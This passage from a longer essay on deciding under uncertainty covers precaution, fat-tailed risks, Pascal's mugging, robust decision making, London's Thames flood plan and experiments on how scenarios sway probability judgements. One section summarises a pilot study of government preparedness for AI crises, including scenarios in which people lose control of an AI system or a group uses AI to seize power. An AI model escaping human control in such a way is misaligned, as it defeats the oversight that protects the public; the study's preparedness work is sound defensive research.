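The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to disregard those they have, when they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to outcomes they could not accept. He took these conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and also required that the feared outcomes be realistic. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change…*,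 call his paper seminal and note that authors increasingly defend a precautionary principle meant only for catastrophes.

A walker who finds some unfamiliar mushrooms and has a decent dinner waiting at home meets all of these conditions. She doesn't know the odds that the mushrooms are poisonous, they would improve her dinner only slightly, and they could kill her. She should leave them alone. If she were starving, leaving them would no longer guarantee her an acceptable outcome, and the argument would fail.

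Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has made the most influential objection to precaution. He argues that a strong precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid any action that might cause serious harm, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Refusing to build nuclear power stations avoids the risk of a meltdown, but it may mean burning more coal. The minister's seed ban also carries a risk, because it could lead to smuggling. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives them guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others.

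This is a strong objection to the broad principle, but Gardiner's version largely avoids it. He requires at least one option with a tolerable worst case, so his rule doesn't apply if every option might end in catastrophe. Defenders can also hold precautions to the same test, so that a ban is acceptable only if it has no comparable worst case. Weaker versions, which fit the cost-loss rule well, only rule out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off worthwhile protection. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign, provided that people also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

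The harder problem is deciding which outcomes count as "realistic". The philosopher Hopster points out that defenders of precaution agree on the need for some such limit but give it different names, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Without a limit, any invented disaster would justify a precaution. But deciding that an outcome is realistic involves judging that it is not too improbable, so a rule meant for people without probabilities still requires a rough estimate of probability. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule can capture precaution and comparing it to the varied practices of navigators.

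If a minister's forecasters give her a range of 1% to 10%, she can compare those rough probabilities with a threshold, and Gardiner's rule does not help her unless she has good reason to distrust the forecasters. If she does, she can use the rule as well as methods that compare the possible regret of each plan.

### When the tail dominates the sum

Extreme outcomes can make a cost-benefit analysis unreliable, even when every outcome has been given a probability. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that such an analysis of climate change might depend almost entirely on the worst outcomes, however unlikely they were. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

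Whether a small probability is enough to justify action depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse. A common economic formula implies that each tenfold fall in living standards is about ten times as bad as the one before. The table compares two invented sets of probabilities under this assumption.

| Living standards fall to | Harm | Chance, falling quickly | Expected harm | Chance, falling slowly | Expected harm |
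|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.008% | 0.8 |

If the chances fall quickly from one row to the next, an analyst can stop after a row or two and leave out very little of the expected harm. If they fall slowly enough, each row adds more expected harm than the one above it, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a tail *fat* when the chances of extreme outcomes shrink slowly.

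Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails because scientists have only limited data for estimating how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and those data are least informative about the most extreme responses. Even if natural variation has thin tails, uncertainty about how wide that variation is makes the tails of a forecast fatter. If harm also rises without limit as living standards approach zero, the expected harm is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that a society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

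Weitzman was criticizing the false confidence of analyses that work from a central estimate and leave out the tail without saying so. He noted that an analyst can make the expected loss finite by capping how bad an outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

William Nordhaus, the economist whose models shaped much of the field, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to very low living standards is unlimited. He argued that the second condition leads to absurd results, because society would then spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation. He also argued that governments can make the worst outcomes less likely by learning as they go and cutting emissions faster if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive.

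Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, not from findings about the climate. But much of Weitzman's warning holds without it. In the table, when the chances fall slowly, the expected harm is 0.1 units if the analysis stops at the first row and 1.5 if it stops at the fourth. A planner should therefore ask how much of her estimate comes from the tail, and whether the measure she is considering would reduce that part of the harm. Sea walls built for one metre of water, for example, prevent a lot of ordinary flooding but do little against three metres.

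### Minute chances of enormous stakes

Nordhaus's asteroid belongs to a family of puzzles about probabilities far smaller than those in most scenarios. The best known comes from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a mugger with no weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. In the figures quoted in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger can do magic at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics.

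The obvious reply is to ignore very small probabilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces this idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714, and describes Bradley Monton's 2019 defence of it under the name "Nicolausian discounting". Smith's 2014 paper *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* defends a weaker version, in which rational people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Some governments also plan only for risks above a minimum probability.

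A probability cut-off for ignoring risks should give the same answer however a risk is described, and simple cut-offs don't. An Effective Altruism Forum article, also called *Pascal's mugging*, gives the example of a 1-in-100 risk of catastrophe per century, which is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A planner with a cut-off of one in a million would take the risk seriously if she measured it per century but ignore it if she measured it per minute. Detailed descriptions cause the same problem. A person's chance of living ten more happy years may be 50%, but every exact way those years could go is extremely improbable, so someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole ten years.

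Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, repair this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. They then show that even the repaired version has serious drawbacks. In their first example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of any extra life, and dies that night.

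Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, it is better to give up a guaranteed good, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a *timid* theory, it is sometimes worse to accept a very slightly lower chance of winning, however much the prize increases. A theory can avoid both only if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

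Timidity has odd consequences, though it may sound like common sense. Suppose one scheme has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where the first would have worked, and 999 in the other 1% of those cases. The second is clearly better. The same change can be repeated, each time multiplying the large number by ten and subtracting one from the small number. After 1,000 changes, the small number is zero and the scheme has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people. Under a timid theory, this final scheme can rank no higher than the original, even though every change was an improvement.

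Recklessness also has problems. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, by Kosonen, describes a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, with a prize that roughly doubles with each flip. The average prize is infinite, so a reckless player prefers an unplayed game to any prize he could win. After winning, he would pay $100 to swap his winnings for a new game. Knowing this, he would pay $50 beforehand to prevent the swap, even though he could keep his winnings for free by choosing not to swap. Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be avoids this problem, but Kosonen notes that a very high limit still leads to conclusions that seem fanatical. She considers the debate unresolved.

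### Why a 1% to 10% scenario is different

The minister can decide without settling that debate. Her programme costs a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth funding if the chance of that loss is above 2%. None of the numbers in this calculation is extreme, and she isn't giving up a certain good for a prize that grows without limit.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a conservative threshold: nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is at least that high. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and people generally consider it prudent that pilots train for it. A 1% chance of catastrophe is ten thousand times larger than one in a million. Even if a measure has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing that catastrophe, the chance that it makes the difference is one in 100,000, which is still above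 the threshold. The measure may still not be worth taking, but only because its cost is too high for the expected benefit.

The evidence behind the number matters more. A reply to that essay proposes that people can reasonably act on probabilities far below one in a million if solid evidence supports them, as it might for an asteroid impact. A figure of 1% can rest on much weaker evidence, because experts sometimes say "1%" when they mean only that they can't rule something out. Suppose a measure is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is at least 0.5%. At 1% it appears to be worth twice its cost, but if the true chance is one in 10,000, it is worth only a fiftieth of its cost.

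A minister also faces many improbable scenarios at once. If she has fifty unrelated ones, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 64%. But she can't pay for every measure that passes its own threshold. Suppose she has £2 billion to spend and these invented options:

| Threat | Chance | Loss the measure would prevent | Cost | Expected saving per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
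| Pandemic | 10% | £60 billion | £1 billion | £6.00 |
| Solar storm | 1% | £400 billion | £1 billion | £4.00 |
| The adviser's catastrophe | 5% | £100 billion | £2 billion | £2.50 |

All three measures are worth more than they cost. But the pandemic and solar storm measures together use the whole budget and save £10 billion on average, while the programme against the adviser's catastrophe would save £5 billion. To justify replacing them, the programme would have to save more than £10 billion on average, so the probability of the catastrophe would have to be above 10%, rather than above the basic threshold of 2%. The basic threshold tests whether a measure is better than nothing, which is the right test only if the money has no better use.

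Measures that work against several threats are easier to justify, because the probabilities of those threats add up. A reserve of emergency generators that would help in ten unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance, has nearly a 10% chance of being useful. A proposal written around a single vivid scenario is likely to understate this benefit, because it includes only that scenario's 1% chance.

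## Planning methods that do not need an agreed probability

The cost-loss calculation worked because forecasters gave the minister a probability. Suppose the crop disease has a rare, extreme form, and one adviser puts its chance at 5% while another says 30%. Neither can persuade the other, and if the minister has to settle their argument first, she may never act. In some planning methods, planners first work out how each plan would perform in many possible futures, and consider the odds only if the choice of plan depends on them.

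### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out one such method, *robust decision making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They worked at RAND, as Kahn had, and were dissatisfied with analysis that finds the best plan for a given forecast. Such a plan can fail badly if the forecast is wrong, and if the people who have to approve it disagree about the forecast, they may end in deadlock. A *robust* plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best plan in any of them.

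Planners start by listing the actions they could take, the uncertain facts they can't control, the ways people might judge the results, and how all of these are connected. For the crop disease, the actions might include seed inspections and a breeding programme, and the uncertain facts might include how fast the spores spread. Some people would judge the results by the cost to taxpayers and others by farmers' income. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions.

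Next, the planners pick a promising plan and have the computer search for futures in which it does badly. Seed inspection, for example, might work well except when the wind carries spores in from abroad. The planners change the plan to deal with that failure, then test the new version for others. After several rounds, they have a plan that works in most of the futures and a short description of those in which it still fails.

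Only then do they need to ask how likely those remaining futures would have to be for a different plan to be better. If the answer is 40%, the advisers who put the probability at 5% and 30% can both accept the original plan.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the interested parties. They used a simple simulation model to generate the futures and ranked the results by four different sets of values. No fixed policy, whether carrying on as before or a crash effort to protect the environment, did well in every case. A flexible policy did better. Governments would set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjust their measures every year to meet them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. The team then tested this policy against surprises that the experts invented.

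This was a demonstration, and the team declined to draw policy recommendations from it. It is evidence that analysts can carry out the method, but not that governments make better decisions by using it.

### Minimax regret and the extreme column

Lempert and colleagues compare plans without probabilities by using regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for a given future. Wack's team had calculated the same measure at Shell. The simplest rule based on regret, *minimax regret*, comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. A planner finds the largest regret each plan could cause and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

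Suppose the minister can wait and spend nothing until the disease arrives, run a small programme of inspections and trial fields for £2 billion, or switch the whole country to a resistant crop for £12 billion. She considers three futures: no disease, an ordinary outbreak, and an extreme outbreak that also affects a second crop. The figures are invented and give each plan's total cost, including damage, in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

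| Plan | No disease | Ordinary outbreak | Extreme outbreak | Largest regret | Largest regret without the extreme outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (6) | 100 (80) | 80 | 6 |
| Small programme | 2 (2) | 4 (0) | 60 (40) | 40 | 2 |
| National switch | 12 (12) | 12 (8) | 20 (0) | 12 | 12 |

If the table includes all three futures, the minister should choose the national switch, because she can never regret it by more than £12 billion. If she removes the extreme outbreak, she should choose the small programme, and the national switch falls from first place to last. Including the extreme outbreak therefore raises her spending from £2 billion to £12 billion.

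Minimax regret gives the same answer whether the extreme outbreak has a 20% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. The one percent doctrine has a similar fault. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be so sensitive to improbable disasters that it produces clearly unreasonable results. They also note that, in a group, one person's fear counts as much as a view everybody else shares.

An extreme future matters to this rule only to the extent that the plans differ in how well they deal with it. If an asteroid would cost the country £500 billion under every plan, no plan causes any regret in that future, and adding it to the table doesn't change which plan the rule favours.

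Robust decision making reduces the need for an agreed probability by leaving probability until the end. Compared with the small programme, the national switch costs £8 billion to £10 billion more in the two milder futures and saves £40 billion in the extreme one. The switch is therefore better on average only if the extreme outbreak has a chance of at least 17% to 20%, depending on how likely the other two futures are. The advisers' disagreement still matters, because the one who says 5% will choose the small programme and the one who says 30% will choose the switch.

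The minister can try to avoid this problem by revising the small programme, which does badly in an extreme outbreak. For another £1 billion, she could store enough resistant seed for a rapid national switch and use it only if the extreme form appears in a neighbouring country. Suppose this plan costs £3 billion if there is no disease, £5 billion in an ordinary outbreak and £30 billion in an extreme one. Its regrets in the three cases are £3 billion, £1 billion and £10 billion, so its largest regret is smaller than that of the national switch.

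This fourth plan has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of an extreme outbreak is between about 4% and 41%, however the remaining probability is split between the other futures. Both advisers can support it without changing their minds. If the minister excludes the extreme outbreak, the small programme is again the best choice, but the fourth plan's largest regret is only £1 billion higher.

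She would not have thought of storing the seed if she had excluded the extreme outbreak from the start. Considering it helped her improve a plan without anyone having to believe it was likely. This seems to me the best use of an improbable scenario. It is safer than including the scenario in a minimax regret analysis, where a single extreme scenario can determine the choice.

### Thames Estuary 2100

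The seed plan relies on a *trigger*, an observable event agreed in advance that starts a further step. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, has used a plan of this kind for London since 2012. The main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that lie on the riverbed and rise to keep out storm tides. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, reports that the Barrier and the estuary's other defences protect 1.42 million people in homes worth £321 billion.

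According to the Environment Agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the planners based the plan on a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but made it adaptable to as much as 2.7 metres. The higher figure came from an extreme scenario, which they commissioned because climate models left out some of the ways ice sheets might collapse. In the first version, experts added up the largest credible rise from every known source and got 4.2 metres. New modelling and evidence about ancient sea levels reduced this to 2.7 metres.

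The planners used the extreme scenario of 2.7 metres to check that the early work would not rule out stronger defences later. Nobody proposed building for that level straight away. This approach is usually called *adaptation pathways*. Planners map several sequences of measures and mark the points where they could switch from one to another. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a training presentation on the plan, describes four such sequences, which together could cope with a rise of more than 4 metres.

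All four begin by maintaining the existing walls and then raising many of those downstream of the Barrier. After that, London could improve the present Barrier, add areas that store floodwater, or build a new barrier farther downstream. If the sea rises very fast, the best choice is probably a barrier with locks. It would close on many ordinary high tides, and boats would pass through the locks.

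London has kept these options open without building any of them, though this requires keeping the necessary land available. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* includes safeguarding land for future defences in the work planned until 2035. The planners already favoured two options, improving the existing defences and building a new barrier at Long Reach, but thought it too early to choose between them for work 60 years away, according to the Agency's *The Thames Estuary 2100 Environmental Report Summary* (2009). The extreme scenario changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the immediate decisions, so the planners could go ahead with the immediate work.

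The planners find the decision dates by estimating when the sea will reach a level that the present defences can't handle, then subtracting the time needed to design, approve and build the next ones. One such limit is an average of about 50 Barrier closures a year, because more would leave engineers too little time for maintenance. Raising the walls upstream lets the Barrier stay open on more high tides, and that work must be finished before closures reach the limit.

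The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, Barrier closures, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as set out in its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Between updates, the dates of the planned defences can change but their heights stay fixed.

The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures of the Barrier, which closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013 but more than ten times in only two other years since it opened. A crude trigger of 50 closures in a year would have been met in 2014 because of one stormy winter.

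The dates changed in 2023, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

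The review also found that the long-term options differed much less than before in their costs and benefits. The Agency therefore kept all of them open, including some that had not been favourites, and promised to reassess them by 2030.

These changes came only partly from the tide gauge readings. The Environment Agency had expected to bring the upstream work forward because it had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides. The new projection, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, was the highest of the scenarios in the national climate projections, and officials chose it as a precaution. They moved the Barrier decision to 2040 after revising their estimate of the time needed for planning and approval before construction. A trigger depends on this lead time as much as on the speed of the threat.

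The plan has passed one practical test, since officials reviewed the evidence on schedule and changed their dates. It will not be clear for decades whether the plan has led to better flood defences, because the most expensive decision is still to come.

Sea level is also unusually easy to plan around. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea would take more than 80 years to rise by 30 centimetres, and gauges would record the rise throughout. The minister's first problem, a catastrophe that might be two years away, could come without that warning. Even a sign that comes early enough is useless as a trigger if the finance ministry then refuses to pay for the response.

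### A pilot for AI crises

When an emergency may leave no time to react, a government has to rely on what it can already do. In *capability-based planning*, officials identify abilities they would need in many different emergencies, such as tracing an attacker or shutting down a network, then check which ones they lack. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this method for crises caused by advanced AI.

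The new study fixed the types of scenario in advance to avoid a mistake from American emergency planning in the 2000s. Officials had drawn up a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, and the list was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of them involved it. The study covered four classes of crisis: people losing control of an AI system, a small group using AI to seize power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI.

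Within each class, the team chose three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyber attacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many actors had the capability, and whether a person had to approve the decisive action. The team then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers, without asking how likely it was. When several fitted, they chose the most severe. This produced just under 30 scenarios across all the classes.

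They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The raters had time for only 13 of the 65 and rated each of those at most twice.

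By their ratings, governments could not usually improvise 12 of the 13 during a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

The team then ranked the capabilities by several decision rules. One counted the scenarios in which a capability helped without severe side effects, another counted those in which nothing could replace it, and a third used only the worst scenarios. Most rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start work on those two before ministers agreed on the probabilities or on how cautious to be.

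Only one rule produced a different ranking. It counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. This suggests that the agreement between the other rules is less impressive than it sounds, because they overlap heavily. All of them give credit to any capability that is at least partly effective.

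Mengesha and colleagues call their pilot's assessments underpowered and hold the specific ranking "lightly". The research team did the ratings, and some are informed guesses because they concern things no state has ever done. The method also doesn't cover how a government should divide a budget or when it should start spending.

For now, they suggest that governments decide which institution would lead the response to each type of AI crisis, and check their working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps cost so little that a government could justify them even if a crisis were very unlikely, with little need for a table of ratings.

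### Does choosing the scenarios bring the probabilities back?

The main objection to these methods is that choosing the scenarios still involves unstated judgments about probability. Planners can't test a plan against every imaginable future, so they leave some out, usually because they think them too unlikely. In the minister's table, including an extreme outbreak moved the national switch from last place to first. An official who wanted the switch would only have to get that outbreak into the table, without arguing that it was likely. If he had to state a probability, his opponents could at least dispute it.

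Lempert and colleagues reply that planners should include any future that the available information doesn't rule out, and should include too many rather than too few. A plan may fail in a future that they wrongly left out. If they wrongly include one, they can re-examine it when the choice turns out to depend on it, and remove it if it proves implausible.

Including absurd futures is useful for finding a plan's weaknesses, since it takes little more than extra computer time, but it is a bad idea when using minimax regret, because an absurd future may determine which plan is chosen. Removing a future because it is "implausible" is also a judgement about probability. But planners make that judgement late, when everyone can see that the future is important, and they can argue about it openly, which is better than silently choosing among thousands of futures.

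Mengesha and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that fixing the questions in advance makes any bias in the choice of scenarios visible, though it doesn't remove it. For example, they compared their scenarios with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two, but most were closer to "Take-off", the world with rapid AI progress, than to "Slow Burn".

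They also concede that without explicit weights "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". Suppose that a capability helps in all eight cyber scenarios and in none of the other 20. It scores 8 out of 28, or 29%. If someone adds eight more cyber scenarios in which it also helps, the score rises to 16 out of 36, or 44%, although the world is no more dangerous. This is the same error as counting energy scenarios to find the chance of a solar boom. The team could correct it by weighting each scenario by its probability, but they chose the method to avoid making such predictions.

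The objection is therefore strong against anyone who uses a share of scenarios, or a largest regret, as a substitute for a probability. It is much weaker against a method for finding how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. The minister's seed plan is the best of her four if the chance of an extreme outbreak is between 4% and 41%, so she can ignore most disagreements about that chance. But if one adviser says 10% and another says 60%, they will support different plans, and she has to find out which of them is better at judging such chances.

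## Experiments on how scenarios change readers' judgements

Reading a vivid account of an event can make people judge it more likely. If one adviser puts the chance of an extreme crop disease outbreak at 60% and another says 10%, the first may know more about crop diseases, or may just have read a vivid account of an outbreak. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s by having people read about or imagine an event and then asking how likely it is.

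In one of the best-known experiments, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 attendees at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations.

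By the conjunction rule, the invasion and the suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. But the group that read about the invasion gave an average estimate more than three times as high. Two other pairs of questions, one of them put to 245 Canadian students, produced smaller gaps in the same direction:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Average | Outcome with a cause | Average |
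|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and suspension | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

(These are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating the average.)

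Participants chose their answers from a nine-point scale on which 0.1% and 0.5% were adjacent options, so the gap between 0.14% and 0.47% is about one step. A minister whose programme is worth funding only if the probability is at least 2% would reject it at either figure.

Each participant also saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers. The experiment shows that at least one group's average was wrong, but it doesn't show which. Perhaps the forecasters who read only about the suspension never thought of Poland and guessed too low. In that case the scenario gave the other group useful information, and the right response would have been to raise the estimate for a suspension by any route.

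### Causes and motives

In other experiments, Tversky and Kahneman looked at which kinds of detail have this effect. They asked 115 students whether a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey of men of all ages, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% of the students chose it. In a version given to another 90 students, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., so the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Only 29% of these students made the same mistake.

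Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a meek, secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and half the students saw a version which added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Among students given the motive, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others. But adding the motive can only make the finding less likely, since he might have killed the employee for another reason, such as revenge.

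Scenario writers routinely supply causes and motives, because a story without them is hard to follow. Each added explanation can make the scenario feel more probable while making it less so. Tversky and Kahneman saw a second danger in judging probability this way. People tend to judge an outcome that needs a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Readers can easily follow a plan to its successful end, but few will list twenty ways it could fail.

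### Does better wording remove the effect?

Some psychologists think these experiments show more about how people interpret words than about how they reason. In ordinary conversation, "probable" can mean something like "believable given what you have just told me", and the more detailed answer is often more believable in that sense. On this view, the participants answered sensibly but understood the question differently from how the experimenters meant it.

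Changing the question makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students made the error of giving a higher second figure. When another group estimated how many out of 100 men fell into each category, only 25% made this error. A third group also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack, and only 11% made the error.

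Wording can't explain everything, though. Tversky and Kahneman also offered 260 students a bet without using the word "probable". The students chose a sequence of colors that would win them $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, which made it seem more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, so choosing it could only reduce the chance of winning. Even so, 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one.

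Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't measure how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. The minister could still ask, "Out of 100 countries in our position, how many would have this disease within two years?", which may get a more careful answer than "How likely is this scenario?" This wording may help less than it did in the heart attack problem, because the other 99 countries would be imaginary, unlike the men surveyed.

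### Imagining an event

A story can affect judgement without offering any explanation. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did.

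In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. The effect may be weaker when people predict a cumulative record than when they predict a single event they can picture, though one experiment with students is weak evidence for that.

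Earlier researchers had asked people to explain how an event might come about, and had concluded that inventing causal links made the event seem more likely. Carroll found that students who also explained the event answered no differently from those who only imagined it. He attributed this to the *availability heuristic*, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If he is right, deleting the weak explanations from a scenario will not fully prevent it from making the event seem more likely, because readers will still imagine the event.

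Writers can also make a scenario more convincing without learning anything new about the world. Eidinow and Ramirez write in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible* that plausibility depends partly on whether a story "feels right" to people who share a culture. They describe how a story becomes plausible in conversation. One person tells it, another objects, and the first keeps revising it until the listener accepts it. The two of them then take it to a third person. Eidinow and Ramirez compare this process to debugging software before its release.

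Eidinow and Ramirez consider this craft useful because it helps planners convey ideas that decision makers would otherwise ignore. But the comparison with debugging also explains why the minister's officials found no outright mistake in their scenario. If its writers had already shown it to twenty critics and rewritten every passage that drew an objection, a twenty-first reader's failure to object would be weak evidence in its favour. Some of those revisions may have corrected factual errors, while others merely made the story smoother. *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) combines an experiment with ideas from philosophy, psychology and linguistics to explain how judgements of plausibility vary with the method used to build a scenario. Two teams using different methods could therefore present much the same future and get different verdicts on its plausibility.

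### Political experts imagine the end of Canada

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested whether scenario exercises would make experts less overconfident. Consultants sell such exercises on the promise that imagining more futures will make clients less attached to their existing ideas. Tetlock had experts work through many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. He reported the results in chapter 7 of his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

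Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006). Tetlock attributed the increase to experts exploring one vivid story after another and finding it increasingly hard to keep the remaining possibilities in mind.

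For example, suppose an expert begins with a 70% chance that Canada stays together, 20% that only Quebec leaves and 10% that the country breaks into several pieces. After working through the stories, she says 75%, 45% and 38%. Each answer might seem reasonable by itself, but they add up to 158%. If she scaled all three down in proportion to total 100%, the chance that the country breaks into several pieces would be about 24%, still more than twice her original figure.

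Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between *hedgehogs*, who interpret everything through one big idea, and *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the exercise affected them more. Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for people outside their field, for stories of change than for stories of continuity, and for stories with more detail. When shown their impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to go back to their earlier probabilities, while foxes tended to keep the new proportions, much like the expert who scaled her three numbers down.

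According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an essay on the book, hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy stayed the same, while the foxes' accuracy got worse. This result is awkward because foxes are the open-minded specialists a minister would want to consult.

The impossible totals are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. But to show that the experts became less accurate, Tetlock had to compare their probabilities with events, and two countries provide few events. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point, so giving a breakup a substantial chance wasn't obviously foolish. LeCompte also describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

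In a later forecasting tournament, the organisers warned participants about this error during training. They taught them to imagine new futures, but also to avoid overpredicting change and to make sure that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%, which a minister can check with simple arithmetic.

### Would a contrasting scenario help?

Scenario planners can reply that they rarely give managers a single story, and that several contrasting ones should keep any one from dominating their thinking. That is reasonable, but companies relied on the method for decades with very little experimental evidence. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning. Yet Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found only three earlier experiments on whether it influenced managers' judgement, and the participants in all three were students.

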